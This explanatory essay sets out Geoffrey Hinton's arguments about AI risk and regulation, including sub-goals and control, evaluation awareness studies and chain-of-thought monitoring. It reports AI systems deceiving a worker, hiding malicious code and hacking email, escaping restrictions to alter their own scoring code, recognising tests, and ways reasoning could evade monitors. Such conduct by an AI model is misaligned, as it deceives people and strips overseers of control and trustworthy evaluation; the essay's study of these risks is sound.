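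These figures surely overstate the difference in useful knowledge. Much of what one copy sends will repeat what the others have found, and a sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject. Hinton has varied the estimate. He told Mitchell that networks are billions of times better at sharing, but the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* gives "millions". His argument would hold even if the estimate were off by much more than that. He also expects sharing to matter more as AI systems begin to act in the world. Nobody can speed up the world to give a single system more experience, but ten thousand copies could together gather 27 years' experience in a day.

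Hinton also compared the brain and language models by size. He told the writer Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have about a trillion. Yet in May 2023 he estimated that a model knows a thousand times as much as a person, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. If both figures are right, a model stores 100,000 times as much per connection, which suggests that backpropagation may be a better way of learning than the brain's.

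Hinton's own remarks to Mounk weaken this inference. A person lives for only about two billion seconds, so the brain has many connections but little experience to learn from, whereas a model must fit trillions of examples into relatively few connections. Backpropagation could be much better at the model's task without being better at the brain's. A standard objection used to be that networks need far more examples than people do. Hinton answered at MIT that researchers had been comparing educated students with untrained networks, and that the difference is much smaller when a student and a large language model both tackle a new task.

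### What he means by understanding

Sharing would make AI well informed even if it understood nothing, but Hinton also believes that language models understand what they read and write. He believed that machines could really think even before there were chatbots. An early profile in University of Toronto Magazine reports that he expected machines modelled on the brain to be smart, not just to seem smart. In 2023 he was saying that existing chatbots already understood.

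His theory goes back to what he calls a tiny language model, which he built in the mid-1980s. He turned the information in some family trees into 112 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and another person. The network received the first two items and had to predict the third. He trained it on 104 facts and kept eight to test it. The network learned six numbers, or features, for each person and relationship, and learned how to combine the features of the first two items to predict those of the third.

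Nobody had specified what the network's features should stand for, but Hinton found that he could interpret them if the training also kept the weights small. They included a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. For the uncle of an Italian in the second generation, the features for "uncle" move the prediction up a generation, so the answer should be an Italian in the first generation. The branch of the family narrows it down further. The network had in effect learned a rule about uncles, although it existed only as weights.

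According to Hinton, large language models do the same thing with many more features and layers of interaction, which let them work out what an ambiguous word means in its context. He told Mounk that the meaning of "cat" is a large set of active features, such as being animate, hairy, domestic and about the size of a breadbox. "Dog" activates many of the same features, which is why cats and dogs seem similar. In his account, understanding a sentence means assigning suitable features to its words, and a model's knowledge of the world lies in how those features interact.

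If this is right, a model can understand a great deal about the world even though people understand very little of how it works. Hinton could interpret all six features in the family-tree network, but nobody can follow the interactions of millions. His view of people's ability to explain themselves had not changed. In the WNYC interview, broadcast in November 2023, he asked Rothman to think about choosing the next word while writing. He said a word comes to mind because it fits, but the writer has "no idea" why, and any explanation afterwards is a story with some truth in it. He had said something very similar in 2018 about employers and their gut feelings. He was now much more impressed by what networks understand, but no more hopeful that they or anyone else could explain it.

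Others on the MIT panel thought the second problem deserved more work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that researchers understood these systems very poorly and needed to do about a hundred times as much research to understand them.

### Why a machine would want control

The last part of the argument concerns what Hinton calls sub-goals, the smaller tasks into which a useful AI system has to divide a large one. Someone who wants to fly to America, for example, must first get to an airport. Different tasks need different sub-goals, but having more control helps with almost all of them. Hinton told Rothman that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise this and conclude that it could do its job better if people stopped interfering. Nobody would have to give it feelings or a desire for power, just as a chess program tries to win without an ego that thinks "I want to win".

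Hinton did not think people could protect themselves by keeping such a system away from machinery, because it could talk them into acting for it. According to Brown, it would have learned to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. In a small example from early 2023, researchers had an AI system hire people online to solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When one worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, points out that deception had become a sub-goal of an ordinary task.

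Control can be useful for almost any goal, but not every system would necessarily try to get it. A system's goals might be too modest to make seizing power worth the trouble, or they might include staying within limits that people had set. Hinton accepted that the outcome depends on AI systems' goals, but he argued that nobody knew how to give them goals that would be useful to people and would never lead them to take over. In October 2023 he went further, telling an audience at the University of Toronto, "My guess is that they will take over", and adding that he hoped he was wrong (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*).

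### May 2023

Hinton told Google in April 2023 that he was resigning, and the news came out on 1 May. He had not signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month halt to developing new systems, and he told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left. On 3 May he said that he had left partly because of his age, 75, and that he did not think Google had done anything wrong.

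Some reports made Hinton sound more remorseful than he was. According to the headline of Prakash's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023), he regretted his life's work, whereas Metz wrote that a part of him did. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) reports that by October he was telling CBS he had no regrets, because of the technology's enormous potential.

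At the end of May, Hinton's name topped a list of hundreds of experts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had signed a 22-word statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention how AI might cause extinction, or regulation, although Fortune described it as a call for urgent regulation. Someone could sign it without accepting Hinton's views on shared weights, understanding or sub-goals.

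He also had no remedy. With climate change, he told Rothman, people know that they must either stop burning carbon or find a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. He knew of no equivalent for AI and could only urge clever young people to work on the problem. But that October he joined 23 other experts in asking governments and technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

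### The critics

Critics who deny that chatbots understand often call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only produce words that are statistically likely to come next, however fluent the result. Hinton replies that this describes a much cruder kind of program. A table of common phrases would show that "chips" often follows "fish and", and could predict words moderately well. But he told Mounk that if the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, no program can predict that word really well without understanding the question.

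The reply assumes that good prediction requires understanding, which is what the critics dispute. Better evidence came later from Anthropic's Dallas experiment, in which replacing the model's internal features for one state with those for another changed the capital it named. That would not happen if the model were just a table of phrases. Even this may not persuade someone who means more by "understanding" than Hinton does. Shalev Lifshitz, a student who debated the question with him in Toronto, was still undecided afterward and thought the answer depended on the definition.

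Another objection is that understanding requires a body. Pietro Perona of Caltech argued at MIT that a system that only reads can learn correlations, but that it has to act on the world and run experiments to learn causes. Hinton's position is close to this. He had said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that a machine could in principle think without senses, but that in practice it is much easier to build an intelligent machine with them. He regards the false statements that chatbots invent as evidence of similarity to people. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes him as saying that "Confabulation is a signature of human memory".

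The dispute about whether AI understands matters less to the danger than either side tends to suggest. A system that is good at achieving its goals is dangerous to people who get in its way, whether or not it understands them in some deeper sense.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disagrees with him about the danger. According to Wright, LeCun argues that researchers understand the models they build well enough that humanity needn't worry about large, dark surprises. The evidence for that understanding is poor. Wright notes that models learned to do several things, including write computer code, before anyone set out to teach them, and Jacob Hilton estimated that in 2026 people still understood almost nothing about the inner workings of the best models. At the Toronto lecture, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel suggested a different reason for hope, that advanced AI might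 find people interesting enough to take their side. Perhaps it will, but Hinton complained that nobody knew how to make sure of it.

In 2023 the threat could fairly be called speculative, because Hinton was relying mostly on analogies and on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. There is now more evidence. At the same Toronto event in November 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. Field reports that the agent then hid what it had done, hacked the email of the software's maintainer, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. The agent treated a person as an obstacle to its task, much as Hinton's argument implies it would, although it was trying to finish one assignment rather than gain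 control in general.

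## From judging results to demanding proof of safety, 2024 to 2026

In 2018 Hinton wanted regulators to judge AI systems by how they perform. He has since backed a stricter rule, arguing with Bengio and colleagues (2023) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that developers of the most powerful systems should have to show that those systems are safe. The paper, which Science published in May 2024, also demands that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. It estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with the subject.

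Some of this money would pay for interpretability. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers could so far test large models only by trial and error, and had to "learn to understand their inner workings". This doesn't contradict what Hinton told Wired, because it calls for research rather than a law that every system must explain itself. But they also wanted regulators to give outside auditors "white-box" access to models' internals, which would be of little use to a regulator who cared only about results.

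Judging by results suits self-driving cars, because a regulator can count deaths per million miles, but nobody can compile such a record for loss of control. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Tests before release can't replace that record. According to Bengio and colleagues, they sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at a task in a test may succeed in a slightly different setting.

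The paper therefore rejects the assumption that powerful new systems are "safe unless proven unsafe". It would require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that identifies the hazards and shows that the system will stay within certain limits. Aircraft makers already produce safety cases. Developers would also be liable for harm they could have foreseen, even if they did not know how the model worked or could not predict its behaviour.

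### Approval on the model of medicines

In his 2024 Nobel speech, Hinton said research was urgently needed on how to prevent AI systems, which he called "new beings", from wanting to take control. Margaret Hoover quoted the line to him in November 2026 on the PBS programme Firing Line. 观察者网 published the interview in Chinese as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

On 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators led by Bernie Sanders, according to KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). One idea at the briefing was to treat AI like a new medicine, reports 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast. Hinton endorsed the idea on that podcast three weeks after the briefing. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he told the host, Nayeema Raza, that a company can't simply invent a drug and sell it. It has to convince the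 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he thought AI should face at least that.

Medicine was also the best example for Hinton's position in 2018, since a drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective but doesn't have to explain how it works. Approving AI the same way would still mean judging it by results, but the developer would have to produce those results before the public was exposed to it.

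The comparison is also weaker because a model has to run before anyone can test it, whereas a drug does nothing while it sits in a laboratory. Hinton himself said on the podcast that a stored model is harmless and that the risk begins when the company runs it. He described a recent case to Hoover in which AI agents escaped their restrictions, communicated with one another, and tried to break into another company's systems to alter the code that scored them. His description fits an attack Constantin mentions, on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. If the agents were still under evaluation, as his account suggests, a rule about release would not have prevented the attack. On 13 October, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter that addresses this problem more directly. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for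 models that can hack, and to record when containment fails.

Hinton wants AI to advance more slowly. He gave an A to a proposal by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to pace the most advanced development, and an A+ to Amodei's courage in making it. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly in the "slow it down, fast" camp. But Hinton doesn't want to stop AI altogether. He told Raza that it is too useful, and that some companies and countries would carry on anyway. He prefers to compare regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake, because governments can use rules and taxes to make socially useful products the profitable ones.

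His timetable makes the proposal harder to carry out. He guessed on the podcast that things might get much worse within a year or two, and a government probably couldn't build an agency like the FDA in that time. Bengio and colleagues had already doubted that governments could quickly acquire the expertise to evaluate advanced AI, which was one of their reasons for wanting developers to prove their own systems safe. They also wanted to spare small, predictable models from unnecessary bureaucracy.

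### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI system may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Hinton discussed AI's capacity for deception with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in an episode of StarTalk that Singju Post (2026) transcribed. According to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton on StarTalk*, he considers AI systems' ability to detect a test and adjust their behaviour an immediate concern.

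Suppose a regulator gives an AI agent 1,000 tests, and it never does anything forbidden. If the agent behaves the same way in real use, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that it will misbehave in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000, because at that rate it would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing every test. But if the agent recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are evidence about real use. With the same confidence, the regulator can then rule out only rates above about 3 in 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is also about 5 per cent. That limit is ten times as high, although the test results are the same.

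Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the exercise with newer models and data.

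Li and colleagues put up to five questions about each transcript to the model, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose. The transcript's rating is the share of answers that point to a test:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here *K* is the number of questions, and each *v* is 1 if the answer points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. The model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model rates two tests 0.8 and 0.4 and two real conversations 0.6 and 0.2, it rates the test higher in three of the four pairs and scores 0.75.

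The 12 models in the newer study scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts. Each company's latest model did better than its earlier ones, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Developers have since released stronger models, which will probably be even better at spotting tests. But part of the measured ability may have nothing to do with tests. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings.

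Neither study shows that models intend to deceive anyone. A model might be able to recognise a test when asked, yet behave no differently during one. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, and say they did not measure whether models act on it. Even that limit depends on honest answers, since a model could hide the ability by answering wrongly.

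Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1 per cent in how readily they complied with requests in the two settings. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that wrote that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But when several teams strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test can therefore affect what a model does, though the effect has usually been small.

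Recognising a test doesn't seem to require any wish to deceive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports signs of this awareness in the internal activity of all six open models examined. In the Olmo family, for which the researchers could examine every stage of training, it was already present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Later training can still make the problem worse. Hinton worries that a system rewarded for good behaviour may learn to pass evaluations instead of behaving well. Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent by the end.

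A model that detects it is being tested could also look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because a simulation has no real consequences. Testing still catches real problems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. A regulator has good reason to act on a result like that, but less reason than in 2018 to be reassured when a model passes.

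### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought may show that it has noticed it is being tested. Hinton is one of four "expert endorsers" of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving in those ways.

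Anthropic's arithmetic experiments showed that a model's account of its own working can be invented. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but argue that on hard tasks some of the real reasoning has to appear in the text. A language model passes information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word fragment, and a result from a late layer can't return to an earlier one. To work on that result further, the model has to write something down and read it back in, as a person uses paper for long multiplication. A plan with enough steps must therefore pass through the text. Monitoring the text is thus most promising for harms that need elaborate planning, and much less so for those that need little thought. Even in a long plan, the incriminating part might fit inside the model's internal calculations and leave only harmless text to read.

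Reading a chain of thought differs from asking for the explanations Hinton opposed in 2018, which were stories people make up after a decision. A chain of thought can be part of how the model reaches the decision. Korbak and colleagues warn that it could also become a made-up story if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good. The pressure to do so could come from users, if companies publish the reasoning and then tidy it up to avoid embarrassment, or from a badly designed rule about explanations.

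The texts may also become harder to read without anyone intending it. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in normal English, and some experimental designs let models reason in internal numbers without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how readable the reasoning remains and consider the results before releasing a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using another language model to check whether the text is legible and covers the reasoning behind the answer.

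Hinton told Hoover that AI agents still communicate mostly in English, so researchers can see them planning to deceive people, but that this is changing fast. He expects agents to develop their own languages eventually, and thinks people will probably be unable to understand their thoughts once they are more intelligent than humans. He compared this with mathematics, where he said most professionals expect AI to create, within ten years at the latest, whole branches that humans can't follow. Mathematics is less worrying because a computer can check a proof step by step even if nobody understands it, whereas no program can check in the same way whether a plan is good for people.

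### Care instead of control

Hinton doubts that people could stay in charge of an AI system even if they could read everything it was thinking. In Toronto in November 2026, Field reports, he compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He doesn't think an off switch would work either, because a superintelligent system would talk whoever held the switch out of pressing it. He told Hoover that AI is already about as persuasive as a person.

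His alternative is to build AI that cares about people. Fortune (2025) reported in August that he had told a conference that AI should have a "maternal instinct". A mother is much more intelligent and powerful than her baby, but she may care about the baby more than about herself. He told Hoover that current training instead produces systems that are very clever and obsessed with getting rewards.

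Nobody can create such care by adding a line of code that tells a model to love people. Hinton told Raza that models first learn from human writing, including its lying and violence, and that developers try to correct them only afterwards. He compared this to raising a child among liars and then telling it to be honest. He suggested that training could start with examples of good behaviour and introduce bad ones gradually. When Hoover asked whether a model could learn to care, Hinton said he thought so, but that very little research had been done. The same week, he told Kennedy that people were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to "share the planet" with superintelligent AI.

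The proposal makes it more important to understand what goes on inside a model. A system that cares about people and one that only pretends to would give the same answers in a test. Hinton recognises this, and said in Toronto that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". People can correct a machine they control when its results turn out badly, but if they depend on its goodwill, they need to know in advance that it is real.

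The comparison is also uncomfortable because it casts people as the baby, who decides little. When Raza suggested that AI might regulate other AI, Hinton answered that it could help with testing and monitoring but that people should not hand over the final judgements about values. A month later he told Hoover that people would not remain in charge. He may have meant the first statement as advice for the present and the second as a forecast, but a superintelligent AI acting as a mother would presumably make many of those judgements itself.

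### Huang's and Li's objections

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's forecasts in September 2026, telling the journalist Ezra Klein, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent risk that AI will wipe out humanity within the next few decades, a figure Huang called "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents talking to each other as science fiction, and that it had since happened.

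Huang is right about the figure. Hinton himself says that experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). A bus company could estimate its crash rate from thousands of journeys, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Without one, Huang cannot show that the risk is small either. Some of Hinton's worst predictions also underestimated AI, because he expected machines to take far longer to reach their present abilities. The two men disagree less about policy than the exchange suggests. In the same interview, Huang said that AI companies should not release systems they lack control of.

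Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the godmother of AI, made a more moderate objection. Hoover recalled that Li accepted AI poses urgent risks but thought talk of extinction was exaggerated and unhelpful as a basis for policy. Hinton answered by dividing those in the debate into experts who had left AI companies to warn the public and people with a financial interest in saying there was nothing to worry about.

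This doesn't answer Li, who never said there was nothing to worry about. She told the US Senate in 2023 that Congress needed to set guardrails on AI (PBS, 2025). Bengio and colleagues answer her better by arguing that present and future harms often have similar causes and remedies, so governments can work on both. Outside auditors, for example, could check for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. Research on making a superintelligent system care about people is harder to justify this way, because it would do little for someone unfairly denied a loan by a bank's algorithm.
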